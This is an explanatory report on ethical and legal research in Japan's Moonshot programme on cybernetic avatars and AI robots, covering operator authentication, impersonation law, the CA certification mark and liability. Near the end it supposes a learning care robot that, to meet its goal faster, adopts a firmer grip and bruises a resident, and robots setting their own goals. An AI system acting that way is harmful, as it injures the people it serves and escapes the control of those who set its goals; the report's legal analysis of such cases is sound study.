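# Ethical, legal and social research in Japan's Moonshot programme on avatars and AI robots

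## The Moonshot programme and its ethical, legal and social research

The Moonshot Research and Development Program is a Japanese government scheme that funds ambitious research, some of which may well fail, towards ten goals, most of them dated 2050. Its founding document, *The basic approach for the Moonshot Research and Development Program* (2018) by the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation (CSTI), cites an ageing and shrinking population, extreme natural disasters and climate change as reasons for the programme. CSTI, a Cabinet Office body, sets the goals, reviews progress in the fifth year and decides whether the work continues for another five. The Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST) runs the two goals that concern avatars and robots, Goals 1 and 3, which both started in December 2020. In each, a programme director oversees a set of projects, each led by a project manager,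 usually a professor.

### Operated avatars and AI robots

Goal 1 is to free people from the limits of body, brain, space and time by 2050. The programme aims to do this with cybernetic avatars, which are robots, on-screen figures or body-extending devices through which people act at a distance or with enhanced abilities. In one Tokyo café, for example, people with severe disabilities serve customers through robots they control remotely.

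The Cabinet Office's *Moonshot Goal 1* page lists the original targets, which covered avatars and human enhancement. By 2030, one person should be able to operate more than ten avatars on a single task, as fast and as accurately as one avatar. By 2050, many people together should be able to operate large numbers of robots and avatars on complex tasks. Anyone who wished should also be able to raise their physical, cognitive and perceptual abilities, for specific tasks by 2030 and to the highest level by 2050. The enhancement targets included public acceptance, since they called for these abilities to be part of a new lifestyle "welcomed by society".

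The term "cybernetic avatar" also stretches a long way. JST's *Moonshot Goal 1* page lists three types:

- "socio" avatars, which extend what individuals and groups can do;
- avatars that a person controls through a brain-machine interface;
- "in-body" avatars, tiny devices that monitor or treat the body from inside.

In March 2026, a member of the government's review panel asked whether it made sense to build the in-body devices and the real-world robots on the same system. Norihiro Hagita, the director of Goal 1, said it did not, and that each of the three types has its own method of remote control.

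Goal 3 aims at robots that learn and act on their own alongside people, without an operator. Its researchers use the term "AI robots" and treat a robot and the AI that controls it as one thing. The Cabinet Office's *Moonshot Goal 3* page gives three original targets for 2050: robots that people feel comfortable with and that grow with them through life, robots that look for scientific principles by themselves, and robots that make their own judgements in places where humans can hardly work. Each had an interim target for 2030. For the first, it was that over 90% of people should feel comfortable with the robot under certain conditions.

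Avatars and AI robots raise different legal and ethical questions because a person decides what an avatar does, while software determines what an AI robot does. With an avatar, one can ask who the person is and whether they had the right to act through that body. An AI robot's software may have kept learning after the sale, so its conduct may trace back to the maker, the owner or no obvious person.

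In practice, the distinction between avatars and AI robots is less clear. Nobody can manually control ten avatars as fast as one, so the 2030 target for Goal 1 presumably called for avatars that do part of the work on their own. Avatars and AI robots can also share a system. According to Hagita, a technical standard for connecting them to each other was finished in September 2025.

### Who does the ethical research

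ELSI stands for the ethical, legal and social issues that a technology raises, and also for the research on them. The usual argument is that this research should start early, while engineers can still change the design. Tadashi Kobayashi, a professor emeritus at Osaka University, made the case to engineers in a 2024 talk, *科学技術・イノベーションと社会*. He argued that what science can do has grown explosively, and that society now has to settle what it may, must and must not do, as well as who decides and how (Kobayashi, 2024).

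Kobayashi heads RISTEX, JST's Research Institute of Science and Technology for Society, which funds research on such questions. RISTEX and the two Moonshot goals therefore have the same parent agency, but this administrative tie alone does not mean that they share staff, money or methods.

The ELSI work in Goal 1 began inside engineering projects, and all three that JST selected in fiscal 2020 took on some of it. Hiroshi Ishiguro, a roboticist at the University of Osaka, leads one, on avatars that serve customers and let people work or study remotely. Kouta Minamizawa of Keio University leads another, on avatars through which people, including those with disabilities, can share skills and experience. Ryota Kanai of the Advanced Telecommunications Research Institute International leads the third, on avatars that people control through brain-machine interfaces. JST says this project considers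 the avatars' ethical implications while developing them. Lawyers and ethicists in such a project see the technology early, but they work under a manager whose main job is to make it succeed.

*Cybernetic Avatars and Society* (Nakano, Kanda and colleagues, 2025), a chapter in the book from Ishiguro's project, proposes guidelines for bringing avatars into society. Its co-authors are engineers and scholars from the humanities and law, including Fumio Shimpo, a law professor at Keio who by then had his own Moonshot project.

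Japan's supplementary budget for fiscal 2021 funded a second call for project managers, which covered Goals 1 and 3 among others, according to CSTI's *総合科学技術・イノベーション会議有識者議員懇談会［公開議題］議事概要* (2022), the minutes of a discussion that September. Shimpo's project came out of this call and joined Goal 1 in December 2022. It focuses on legal and social questions, but it also develops technical ways to prove that a given operator is really connected to a given avatar and entitled to use it. Shimpo's group widened the acronym ELSI to E3LSI, adding economic and environmental issues to the ethical, legal and social ones. It aims to create a new branch of jurisprudence for AI, robots and avatars by 2050.

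Goal 3 had no project of this kind and relied instead on a study group of outside scholars, led by the sociologist Toshio Tomoeda. The group met with the goal's eight project teams during fiscal 2024 and early fiscal 2025. JST's *目標３ ELSI 論点整理* (2025), the resulting issues paper, goes through the ELSI questions project by project. Outsiders are freer than project members to raise awkward points, but the paper is dated November 2025, the last month of the goal's first five years, when little of those projects was left to influence.

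### The issues that avatars raise

The best short overview of the subject is *Exploring the ethical, legal, and social implications of cybernetic avatars*, a review by Ryuma Shineha of Keio University published in a robotics journal in January 2026. Shineha (2026) found that few publications yet address the ELSI of cybernetic avatars specifically, and therefore draws mostly on three neighbouring fields and considers what also applies to avatars.

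Research on social robots adds concerns about dignity and manipulation. A robot that imitates feeling may deceive its user, and a lonely user may grow attached to it and withdraw from other people. The concerns are greater in care homes and hospitals, where patients may lose human contact, trust between patients and staff may suffer, and ideas of what good care is may change.

Work on virtual worlds raises problems of identity and data. Software can record almost everything a person does through a virtual body, and an intruder who takes over that body can pass for its owner. The law also has gaps. For instance, it is unclear whether an attack on someone's avatar in a virtual space should count as a crime. Other problems include harassment, deepfakes and disputes over intellectual property.

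The third field is exoskeletons and other wearable devices. Concerns include military or discriminatory use and dependence, since a person whose working life relies on a device is vulnerable if the company that supports it goes bankrupt or leaves the market. Such devices also make the distinction between ability and disability less clear, which matters for a programme that promises enhancement to anyone who wants it.

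A few problems seem specific to avatars. Shineha cites research by Arisa Ema at the Tokyo café, where some customers believed that nobody was inside the robot and made offensive remarks that the operator heard. Social robots and ordinary video calls don't quite produce this situation, in which a person at work is present but looks like a machine.

Shineha's finding that avatars have been little studied is an informed judgement rather than a measurement. The paper, which Shineha describes as an interim report and a minimal overview, gives no search method or count of papers screened. Its reference list is consistent with the finding, since only about seven of the 24 entries deal with cybernetic avatars or the robot avatars already in use. The Moonshot projects produced several of those seven. Shineha also describes guidelines on employing people through avatar robots, published in 2024 by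 the project of Minamizawa, who works in the same graduate school as Shineha. So far, much of the thinking about what could go wrong with these avatars comes from the programme that is building them or from people close to it.

### The November 2025 decision

CSTI had to decide by the end of November 2025 whether the two goals would continue. The Cabinet Office's one-page summary of the draft evaluation results, *ムーンショット型研究開発制度の進捗状況等の評価について* (2025), recommended continuing both with changed targets. According to the summary, Goal 1 had made more progress than expected and would get more demanding targets, while Goal 3 had made steady progress and would get a new research organisation. CSTI adopted the recommendation in November, and the second phase began on 1 December 2025.

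JST's own outside evaluators rated Goal 1 even more highly. In March 2026, JST told the panel that oversees the programme that these evaluators had judged the results to be far beyond expectations and Japan to be the current international leader in the field. The Cabinet Office's minutes of that meeting, *第１８回ムーンショット型研究開発制度に係る戦略推進会議 議事概要* (2026), also record that a panel member asked how much more productive avatars would make an industry than ordinary robots and automation would. Hagita replied that he could not yet give figures.

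The case for changing Goal 3 rested more on events abroad than on Goal 3's own results. Its researchers had built prototypes for housework, nursing support and care, and had tested the installation of solar panels on a simulated lunar surface. Meanwhile, companies, especially in the United States and China, had begun connecting generative AI to humanoid robots and testing them in factories and warehouses. CSTI's draft evaluation, *ムーンショット型研究開発制度５年目評価について（案）（目標３）* (2025), concluded that Goal 3 should concentrate on general-purpose humanoids. Its reasoning was that people design tools, objects and buildings for the human body, so a robot with that shape can fit in everywhere.

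| | 2030 targets at the start | Targets since November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal 1 | One person operates more than ten avatars as well as one; enhancement for specific tasks, with a lifestyle that society welcomes | A common base that makes avatars safe, secure and reliable; avatars for remote work that can attract private investment; brain-controlled and in-body avatars with funding for clinical trials |
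| Goal 3 | Robots that over 90% of people feel comfortable with, under certain conditions; robots that help to solve specific scientific problems; robots that work under human supervision in specific circumstances | By 2030, a prototype humanoid that completes set tasks at particular sites with human support and can attract private investment; the groundwork for one that can handle any situation |

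The targets of both goals now include private investment, but their measures of public reception are weaker. Goal 3 keeps its 2050 aim of robots that people feel comfortable with. Its 2030 target, however, replaces the 90% figure with an unquantified requirement that the humanoid work without awkwardness "for practical purposes". Hagita's summary of the new Goal 1 targets includes no equivalent of the lifestyle that society would welcome, though it puts safety, security and reliability first, as a separate target.

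### ELSI in the second phase

In November 2026 JST still listed all seven Goal 1 projects, including Shimpo's, and the description of Shimpo's project included its E3LSI research. The goal's advisers include a practising lawyer. All seven project managers share responsibility for the new target on safety and reliability, and Hagita has put Ishiguro in charge of it. One of the planned methods is red and blue teaming, in which one group attacks a system and another defends it. Hagita did not mention legal or ethical work when describing the plan to the March 2026 meeting. The omission may mean little, since a whole project already exists for that work, but it leaves unclear how much say Shimpo's group has in the common base.

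Other Moonshot goals were more explicit about ELSI at the same meeting. The director of Goal 6, on quantum computers, assigned ELSI to the project on applications, because the machines will affect society through their applications. According to the minutes of the meeting's second day, Goal 2, on predicting disease, has six people drafting ELSI guidelines for publication by March 2027. Goal 8, on controlling extreme weather, has published principles for responsible research, and Goal 9, which studies the mind, has written guidelines for its researchers.

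Goal 3 has changed almost entirely. Yasuo Kuniyoshi of the University of Tokyo has replaced Toshio Fukuda as director, and JST invited new applications. JST's *Moonshot Goal 3* page now lists fourteen projects selected in fiscal 2026 and labels the earlier ones "past". At least one earlier line of work continues in a new form, with Waseda University's care robot project under a new manager and almost the same title. Still, the issues paper of November 2025 describes a set of projects that no longer exists in that form, and someone would have to repeat the exercise for the humanoids.

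One of CSTI's conditions for continuing Goal 3 was a plan for working with Goal 1 on basic technology, international standards, and ethical, legal and social issues. The March 2026 panel or an earlier one was to approve the plan before the fiscal year ended. When the March panel met, Goal 3 had a director but was still interviewing candidates to manage its projects. JST promised to report on the research plan later, and Hagita expected exchanges between the goals to continue once Kuniyoshi's team was in place.

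Only one of the fourteen project descriptions mentions ELSI. In that project, Chihiro Nakagawa of Osaka Metropolitan University is developing a humanoid with wheeled feet to travel on pavements and make deliveries. The team will study how the robot behaves when it passes people or walks beside them, and will use the results in the robot's design and control and in the project's ELSI work. Several other projects deal with physical safety, for example through robot hands and arms whose mechanics prevent them from exerting dangerous force even when the software fails.

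## Identity, impersonation and the certification of avatars

Hirokazu Kumazaki, a psychiatrist at Nagasaki University, has worked in Ishiguro's project on treating patients on remote islands through avatars. Lawyers from Shimpo's project began to look at the legal problems of this work in fiscal 2023, according to Shimpo's *実施状況報告書 2023 年度版*, the project's progress report for that year. Suppose that a doctor on the mainland sees an island patient through a robot. The patient cannot tell from the robot's face who is speaking, which raises three separate questions. Shimpo's project is developing a technology for each, and JST's *Realization of a Society that can Use Cybernetic Avatars Safely and Securely* (2023) defines them roughly as follows:

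- Is the operator who she claims to be? Operator authentication checks the identity of the person at the controls.
- Is the robot the genuine one? CA authentication checks that nobody has hijacked the robot or put an imitation in its place.
- Is she the person connected to it now? CA notarisation proves the link between this operator and this robot. In Shimpo's *実施状況報告書 2022 年度版*, it also covers her legal right to use the robot.

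Checks on the operator, the robot and the connection between them can give different results. A real doctor might unknowingly speak through a counterfeit robot that records the consultation, or an impostor might operate the clinic's own robot. Even if the doctor and the robot are both genuine, someone else may have taken over the connection between them.

The project has not used these terms consistently. In a later summary, JST describes CA authentication as the patient's way of checking the operator through the robot, and CA notarisation as the check that the robot is genuine. The later version makes clear that the patient needs a way to check, because a clinic's computer may have confirmed the doctor's login while the patient, who sees only the robot, cannot tell.

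### Continuous authentication

A password or fingerprint shows who started a session, but not who is in control twenty minutes later, when the doctor may have left her desk or an attacker may have taken over the connection. Shimpo's project therefore aims to keep checking the operator's identity throughout the session without restricting her movement. This is harder than unlocking a phone, because the system must recognise her while she turns her head, talks and uses her hands.

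The project combines "short-term" authentication, which checks the operator's body at the start of a session and again during it, with "long-term" authentication, which looks for habits that emerge only over long observation.

For the short-term checks, researchers at Osaka University built equipment that records an operator during an online conversation. Several cameras film the face, irises and hands, while a microphone, a wrist sensor and a brainwave recorder collect other signals. Their face-recognition prototype uses an existing method that groups video frames and gives more weight to the clearer groups, such as those showing the face from the front. The method then merges the groups and calculates how well the result matches the registered person. The prototype runs in a web browser on laptops and phones.

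Such systems need data from many people. The project started with 503 volunteers and five kinds of signal in fiscal 2022, and by the end of fiscal 2023 it had data from 912 people and eight kinds:

- photographs of the whole body, including the face;
- brainwaves;
- voice;
- irises;
- palm veins;
- heartbeat and related signals;
- handwritten signatures, captured electronically;
- gait.

Each of the 912 people supplied at least five of the eight kinds of signal. The collection later grew to 1,099 people and eleven kinds of signal, and JST's *令和 7 年度プログラム外部評価（中間評価）について（目標 1）* (2026) calls it the largest of its type in the world.

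Despite the size of the collection, evaluators found in August 2025 that the practical value of combining these signals was unclear and that the project's face recognition, taken alone, fell short of the international standard. In their evaluation, reported in JST's *令和 7 年度プロジェクト外部評価（中間評価）について（目標 1）*, they also urged the project to use outside benchmarks such as those of NIST, the US standards institute. The criticism of the face recognition is serious because the project relies mainly on the face for continuous checks.

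Yin Chen of Reitaku University is working on a different kind of evidence, the radio signals of the devices that the operator and the robot carry. Small hardware differences make each transmitter distinctive, even among devices of the same type. Chen's team recorded Wi-Fi and Bluetooth signals from 123 devices, all of the same type to make the task harder, and measured five features of each signal, including its drift from the intended frequency. When the team plotted the results, signals from different devices formed separate clusters.

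That was a preliminary test, and Shimpo's 2023 report gives no error rate for it. A radio fingerprint identifies a device, not the person holding it, so a thief with the doctor's phone would pass. Radio fingerprinting seems better suited to confirming the robot's identity or backing up a check of the operator's face or voice.

The research on habits began with computer games. Rie Yamaguchi's group at the University of Tokyo analysed tournament data from the shooting game *Counter-Strike: Global Offensive* and found that a character's behaviour, such as where it looks, reveals something about who is playing. Individual traits showed even though a character controlled through a device moves more simply than a person in real space. The group reasons that a game character is a kind of avatar, so a robot's movements should reveal its operator too. That is plausible, but a doctor who talks to patients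 through a robot may leave a much weaker pattern than a competitive player.

Tetsushi Ohki's team at Shizuoka University, also part of the project, studies how attackers might respond. The team built a prototype that recognises operators by the facial expressions they produce on a robot, then created fake samples to try to fool it. It is also looking for physical features of a robot that are hard to forge, to help detect pirated copies of an authorised avatar.

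### What the law protects

If someone impersonating a doctor gets past the identity checks, the doctor has to rely on the law. Japanese law protects a person's name and likeness through personality rights, which courts derive from individual dignity and autonomy. Celebrities also have a right of publicity, which covers the commercial value of their name and image. Defamation and privacy law may also help, depending on what the impostor does.

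These protections rest on the assumption that people appear as themselves. If the doctor works through a mass-produced robot, an impostor can pretend to be her without using her face. She could complain about the use of her name or the damage to her reputation, but the robot's appearance is not her likeness. The CPS Research Group at Keio University, which is linked to Shimpo's project, published a book on such problems in October 2025. CPS Research Group (2025) explains that the present legal system assumes that the main actors are living people and legal entities.

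Intellectual property law can protect an avatar's design, but the right belongs to the design's owner, who may not be the avatar's operator. Yuko Kimijima's team at Keio found that Japanese design law protects virtual objects less broadly than French law does, and that a trademark owner may have to show that a virtual product is similar to the physical goods for which the mark is registered. However, a 2023 amendment to the law on unfair competition extended the ban on copying a product's shape to digital spaces. The team also found that the outcomes of past disputes over characters varied with the type of character and with whether each version was two- or three-dimensional.

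The closest thing to a general right against impersonation comes from a 2016 Osaka District Court case, described in Kaori Ishii's talk on avatars and privacy, *アバターのプライバシー問題* (2022). Someone had posed as the plaintiff on an internet forum, and the plaintiff asked for the poster's details, arguing that impersonation alone violated an "identity right". The court accepted that people have an interest in remaining the same person in the eyes of others. It said an impostor might violate that interest even without defamation or a breach of privacy, for example if others came to accept the false persona as real and the victim could no longer live a normal life. But the court rejected the request because there was no clear agreement on where to draw the line.

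VTubers are entertainers who perform online as animated characters. An insult may be aimed at the character but harm the person behind it. Masahiro Sogabe's team at Kyoto University examined court rulings on VTubers under constitutional and civil law. On the civil law side, the team cautiously concluded that the idea of an avatar as a legal extension of the person at least deserves consideration.

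For its constitutional argument, the team drew on the right to control one's self-image, a theory that Ishii also discusses. The constitutional scholar Toshiyuki Munesue described this right in a 1992 book as the freedom to control how others see you, and so to form different relationships with different people. It suits avatars well because someone may want to be a doctor in one avatar and a cartoon cat in another. Under this theory, someone who hijacks an avatar wrongs the victim by taking over her relationships, whether or not the avatar looks like her.

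The right is still a scholarly proposal, and its limits are unclear. Ishii, a privacy scholar at Chuo University who worked on the subject for Ishiguro's project, asks whether the right should protect an image that has almost nothing to do with the real person. She tentatively suggests that privacy law could protect the link between an avatar and the personality its operator wants to express. But an operator who is free to express a chosen personality can also use that freedom to deceive.

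Ishii distinguishes five cases, from an avatar that looks just like its operator to one that copies someone else's appearance and personality. The fourth is the most awkward because the operator borrows a real person's appearance but labels the avatar as fake. Ishii cites the American legal scholars Mark Lemley and Eugene Volokh, who argue that a clear label would generally defeat claims for defamation or violation of publicity rights. But they worry that an immersive virtual reality experience may affect how people see the victim even when they know it is false. Private individuals may suffer more than celebrities, whose public image has many other sources.

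### Anonymity, biometrics and care data

Better proof of identity could remove one of the main attractions of avatars. Operators can hide their age, sex, race or disability, and Ishii notes that others may then judge them on ability alone. But hiding this information may reduce trust, especially in business. One person may also use several avatars, and several people may share one. Ishii raises a real-name rule and an identity management system as options but does not settle on either.

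How much an operator should reveal surely depends on the task. A café customer needs to know only that the café has authorised the robot's operator, whereas a patient needs to know that the operator is a particular doctor. In principle, a system could verify the café worker without telling the customer who she is. The café or the authentication service would still know, so her anonymity would depend on how well they protected their records.

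Continuous authentication makes those records more sensitive because it may involve hours of face, voice and heartbeat data. If movements reveal the operator, as the game research suggests, someone with enough recordings might also be able to identify a person who uses an avatar to stay anonymous.

Shimpo's team recognises that people may dislike handing over biometric data and that the data can leak. One of its answers is a device that electrically stimulates the forearm muscles, making the user's fingers press keys involuntarily. The keystrokes depend partly on the user's body and serve as the credential, so the system never has to read the biometric data itself. The team has built a proof of concept and applied for a patent. The idea is ingenious, but doctors seem unlikely to tolerate the stimulation throughout a consultation.

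Goal 3 faces a related problem because its care robots may collect data on a person's health and daily life that could improve the care of others. In JST's issues paper, the Goal 3 study group considers whether such data is private property or a public good.

The case for treating personal data as private property is that it expresses who someone is, so that person should control it. A company that invests in making data useful may also have a claim to it. But much data becomes valuable only when combined with other data, and many people can use the same data without using it up. If one company keeps data to itself, society may miss better uses of it.

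The case for treating data as a public good is strongest for rare diseases, where researchers need to pool information from many places to find good treatments. But circulating the data freely could expose patients to discrimination. It could also discourage investment, since competitors would benefit from data they had not paid to collect. The study group therefore recommends weighing the benefits and drawbacks case by case.

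The group also doubts that consent protects people well in a complex digital society. Japanese lawyers usually base privacy on Article 13 of the constitution, which guarantees the pursuit of happiness. The group points out that the same article could support more sharing of personal data, if it gives people care that suits them better. This argument is reasonable, but it gives a lot of discretion to whoever weighs privacy against better care, and a care home or robot company has an interest in the result.

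Japanese law already offers two ways to reduce the risk. A company can pass anonymised data to others without consent if it has processed the data so that nobody can identify the person or restore the original. Pseudonymised data, which can identify someone when combined with other information, is mainly for use within an organisation, which may not pass it on. According to the study group, critics find the rules for anonymisation complicated and unclear. Robots make anonymisation harder still, because a care robot may record the voices, faces and gaits that Shimpo's project uses to identify people.

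### The conformity assessment scheme and the CA mark

In 2022, Ishii proposed that avatars should be certified before use to show that they respect other people's rights and can resist impersonation. Safeguards after release might include a public register, compulsory accident reporting, penalties for impostors and a way to stop a misused avatar remotely. Ishii modelled the proposal on the European Union's draft AI law of April 2021.

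Shimpo developed a broader proposal for Japan in 2023. It called for standards that would be compulsory in practice, rules for how organisations manage AI, and a body to supervise and enforce them. The avatar version, the CA conformity assessment scheme, has five parts:

1. a definition of the avatars that it covers;
2. the scope of the assessment;
3. the elements that make up an assessment;
4. the management standards that apply;
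5. a CA mark for certified avatars.

The mark is the most visible result so far. Shimpo's and Ishiguro's projects designed it together and put it on the backs of robots in Ishiguro's pavilion at Expo 2025 in Osaka. *What is the Shimpo Project on Cybernetic Avatars?* (Shimpo, 2025) describes protections like those on banknotes and passports, including microscopic text, special ink and a hologram. A phone app can read a hidden digital watermark, confirm that the mark is authentic and show the avatar's registration details.

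The fourth part of the scheme has had a published standard, JIS Q 42001:2025, since 20 August 2025. It sets requirements for how an organisation manages the AI systems it develops, provides or uses. It is the Japanese version of an international standard and applies to AI in general. JST credits Shimpo and other project members with leading the work on it. ISMS-AC, a Japanese accreditation body for information management systems, has also begun work under the scheme. An accreditation body normally checks the certifiers that audit organisations.

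The island patient could therefore learn something from a JIS Q 42001 certificate about how the clinic or the robot's supplier manages AI. The certificate would not show that this robot is safe or that the doctor is operating it, because someone can hijack a robot even when the organisation that owns it has good procedures.

The CA mark is supposed to go further. Shimpo writes that it shows an avatar has met criteria for matters such as security, privacy and ease of operation. But neither Shimpo nor JST explains who assessed the Expo robots, which tests they used or what the results were. The robots carried the mark by May 2025, about three months before the Japanese standard was published. The stated purpose at the Expo was to publicise the scheme, so it is safer to treat those marks as a demonstration than as proof that the robots had passed a full assessment.

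A phone scan can establish only that the mark is authentic and that the register contains an entry for the avatar. That would help the patient decide whether the robot is genuine, provided nobody has moved the mark from another machine. The patient would need a live link to the authentication system to learn who is operating the robot now, and the published descriptions of the mark do not include one.

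The CA mark appears to be voluntary. JST compares it to the PSE mark, which Japanese law requires on many electrical products, but cites no such law for avatars. The comparison describes what the CA mark might become. Shimpo's plan for standards that are compulsory in practice is still a proposal, although companies can already seek certification under JIS Q 42001.

JST also presents the scheme as ahead of the EU, which is hard to accept because Ishii was already borrowing from the EU's draft in 2022 and the EU's AI law entered into force in August 2024. The much smaller claim that Japan is early in designing a mark specifically for avatars may well be true.

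### The evaluators' verdict

Shimpo's project received 2.3 billion yen in research funding in the programme's first phase, about a quarter of what Ishiguro's received. The evaluators gave it grade A, which means that its plans and results were broadly appropriate, but four of the seven Goal 1 projects received the higher grade, S. JST calls this an external evaluation, but under its rules the programme director evaluates the projects with help from advisers, so Hagita was judging part of his own programme.

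The evaluators praised the conformity assessment scheme, the CA mark, the work on JIS Q 42001 and the research on ethical and legal issues. Their main criticisms were about authentication. JST let the project continue on condition that it reorganise and strengthen the authentication team, work more closely with the projects that build robot and on-screen avatars, and test its systems in real settings against a range of attacks.

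## Responsibility when an avatar or a learning robot causes harm

When an avatar injures someone, its operator is normally the first person held responsible. *A Preliminary Study on Legal Issues Associated with Cybernetic Avatar Society* (Idei, Akasaka and colleagues, 2022), a short, non-peer-reviewed technical report from Minamizawa's project, starts from this rule and treats the avatar as a tool. Surgical robots are treated the same way today, since they only reproduce the surgeon's hand movements and the surgeon remains responsible for the operation.

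The rule helps victims only if they can identify the operator, and Japanese law has no established procedure for that. If the harm happens in a virtual space, they can ask the platform for the user's details under the law on internet providers, but the platform may never have verified those details. Authenticating operators therefore matters for compensation as well as trust.

### Shared and automated control

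Researchers have built a robot arm that several people operate at once. One person can rotate it while another bends it. Idei and colleagues imagine such an arm hitting a passer-by while carrying equipment on a building site. Under Article 719 of Japan's Civil Code, people who jointly cause harm each owe the victim full compensation. In the Yokkaichi pollution case of 1972, the court held that people's conduct is joint if society would regard it as a single act. A person's contribution need not have been enough to cause the harm on its own.

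Operators who share a task would therefore probably be liable together. This helps the passer-by, who can claim the whole sum from any of them, but is harsh on an operator who controlled only the rotation. Idei and colleagues suggest that the company connecting the operators to the machine may sometimes be liable too. They say lawyers still have to work out how to assess causation.

There is less research on the opposite case, in which one person operates many avatars. Minamizawa's project held a study session on multiple bodies and legal liability in February 2022, but the results listed in JST's *Designing the ethics and institutions for a CA society* (2023) concern the protection of avatar workers, the law that governs contracts and the governance of platforms. Suppose that one of ten robots knocks over a customer while its operator is attending to another robot. The employer seems the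 better party to sue, because it gave her all ten to watch.

Partial automation makes it harder to say what the operator did. Nakano and colleagues propose a cashier avatar whose software turns a remote worker's rude remarks into polite ones. If the software softened a blunt allergen warning so much that the customer missed it, the customer could fall ill even though the worker had said the right thing. The chapter's guidelines recommend telling users when AI is operating an avatar, which would alert the customer but would not settle who should pay for the harm.

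For accidents, Idei and colleagues propose special avatar insurance, stricter identity checks by avatar providers, and logs of what each operator did. They would implement these measures through co-regulation, in which industry writes and applies the detailed rules while the state sets the framework, checks that the rules work and reinforces them where necessary. Technology changes too fast for legislation alone, they argue, and purely voluntary rules may go unenforced. They accept that some laws, such as labour law, override any agreement between the parties.

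The logs seem the most useful of these measures, because all three hard cases depend on who or what controlled the avatar at a given moment. But the company that keeps the logs may also be a defendant, so the state would have good reason to decide what the company must record and how long it must keep the logs.

### Avatars as agents or legal persons

Because an avatar is neither a human being nor a legal entity such as a company, Shimpo concludes in the chapter by Nakano and colleagues that Japanese law treats it as a thing, whether it is a robot or software. Souichirou Kozuka of Gakushuin University, who leads the work on avatar law in Shimpo's project, considers whether this should change. Kozuka (2024), in *The avatar law and (cyber) transnational contracts*, sets out three options, each of which could borrow from existing law:

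- The avatar is a device that a person or company uses. The relevant law would be that on identity management and trust services.
- The avatar is an agent of that person or company. The law of agency would help to determine when its acts bind them.
- The avatar is a separate legal person. Countries would then need rules for recognising each other's avatars as persons.

Kozuka treats the choice as a policy decision and says lawmakers should weigh the economic and social effects of each option. The article is mainly about trade in virtual worlds, and the agency option fits contracts much better than injuries. Someone who sends an avatar to buy goods wants it to make deals, so it is fair to hold them to those deals. That reasoning does not extend to an avatar that runs into a pedestrian, because the user did not authorise the collision.

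Shimpo draws on an older debate that was also about contracts. In 2000, Shimpo and a co-author, Kerr, compared contract-making software with slaves in ancient Rome, who had no legal personality but could still do business for their owners. In American law, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act allows two programs to form a contract even if no human knew of it or reviewed its terms.

Matsuo and Kunifumi Saito, a researcher in Shimpo's project, examined the idea of giving avatars legal personality. According to Shimpo's 2023 report, they divided the people with a stake in an avatar into those who control it, like a company's shareholders, and those entrusted with running it, like its directors. They proposed allocating rights and responsibilities on that basis. For example, if a hospital owned an avatar and an outside firm operated it, the hospital would be like a shareholder and the firm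 would be like a director, with a duty to act in the hospital's interest.

The comparison is helpful because an avatar's operator is often not the only person with power over it. But it also carries over a weakness of company law. Shareholders normally lose no more than they invested, so if the avatar owned nothing but its own hardware, an injured patient could recover very little. A law that made avatars legal persons would have to require them to hold money or insurance.

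International discussion has not settled the legal status of avatars either. Before a symposium in Tokyo in September 2024, UNIDROIT (2024), an intergovernmental body that works to harmonise private law, asked whether an avatar is property, a person, an independent legal person or something new. UNIDROIT's *Metaverse Conference Agenda* (2025) lists a panel on personhood for a meeting in Rome in June 2025.

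### Autonomy and the people who set the goals

Responsibility is the central legal question in the Goal 3 study group's issues paper of November 2025 because an AI robot has no operator to blame. The paper's stated purpose is to organise the issues, not to provide detailed guidelines, so it gives robot makers no rules to follow. The evaluators in JST's *ムーンショット型研究開発事業 令和 7 年度プログラム外部評価（中間評価）について（目標 3）* (2025) praised the group for publishing an internal report and hoped that it would help similar robot projects, but they did not assess its arguments.

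In JST's issues paper, the group assumes that robots will have conditional autonomy in 2030 and full autonomy in 2050. The 2030 robot does much of its work alone, but in a limited setting, with limited options and some outside help such as remote control. The 2050 robot receives a goal and finds its own way to achieve it, possibly in an open environment and by means nobody listed in advance. The group compares the change to releasing something from a pen into the wild.

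"Autonomy" here has its engineering meaning. An automatic machine carries out a judgement that a person has already made, while an autonomous one makes the judgement itself. Kant used the word to mean a rational being's ability to bind itself by a moral law of its own making. The group says that robots lack the consciousness, reason and morality that philosophers associate with autonomy, and doubts that they will have them at a human level by 2050. A robot can therefore be fully autonomous in the engineering sense without being a suitable object of blame.

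The dates are less convincing. The study group concedes that robots could be fairly common by 2030 but assumes that they will not be. CSTI's own 2030 target still assumes human support, which fits the idea of conditional autonomy. But CSTI also stated in its draft evaluation of Goal 3 that the humanoid trials abroad had greatly changed the situation since the goal was set, and the first people hurt by a humanoid may well be hurt by one from outside the programme.

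Progress will also differ between uses. In discussing disaster response, the group concludes that it would be a triumph if remote control were good enough for such work in ten years. Liability rules would be better based on what a robot can do and where it works than on a timetable, and the group itself suggests classifying robots by situation and use.

The group's main argument is that people and their organisations remain responsible for the results of a robot's actions, however much freedom it has in choosing its means, because a person gave it both the goal and the freedom. The group cites the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who holds that a machine can be an agent without bearing responsibility.

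The group also describes the kind of robot that most challenges this argument. It moves around collecting data, learns from it and changes its behaviour, which in turn changes the surroundings from which it collects more data. Suppose a care robot's goal is to get residents out of bed promptly. After hundreds of lifts in one care home, it learns that a firmer grip saves time, and it bruises a frail resident.

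People set the goal, but no one chose the grip. The maker, which chose the learning method, can say that the robot was safe when it left the factory, and the care home, which chose the goal, can say that it had no way of knowing what the robot was learning. The argument shows that people are behind the harm, but not which of them should pay or whether any of them was careless. The group expects responsibility to be divided according to each party's role, which is sensible but gives a court little guidance on how to divide it.

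The group makes a more promising suggestion when it remarks that the debate will eventually be about how to limit a robot's freedom. Whoever decides how much a robot may learn after delivery could be held responsible for that decision, and a court would not have to treat the grip as something a person chose.

The argument also depends on robots never setting their own goals. The group admits that a robot that did so could threaten humanity's survival, and that ELSI research would then have to address that risk. It suspects that AI will never gain this kind of autonomy, but gives little reason and says elsewhere that it does not know. Its account of responsibility therefore does not cover the case in which the harm could be greatest.

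Even without such a dramatic change, goals are hard to separate from means. A robot told to look after someone's mother has to decide what to aim for on a given morning. The 2050 robot would make such decisions all the time, and its owner would have set its goals only as loosely as an employer sets an employee's.

### Legal personality as a convenience

According to JST's issues paper, few people take legal personality for robots seriously, mainly because it could shield malicious humans who act through them. The group thinks the debate may return if humanoids become more like people. It also points out that a robot need not be like a person to have legal personality, drawing on a 2024 article by Takehiro Oya, a law professor at Keio who joined the group in 2025.

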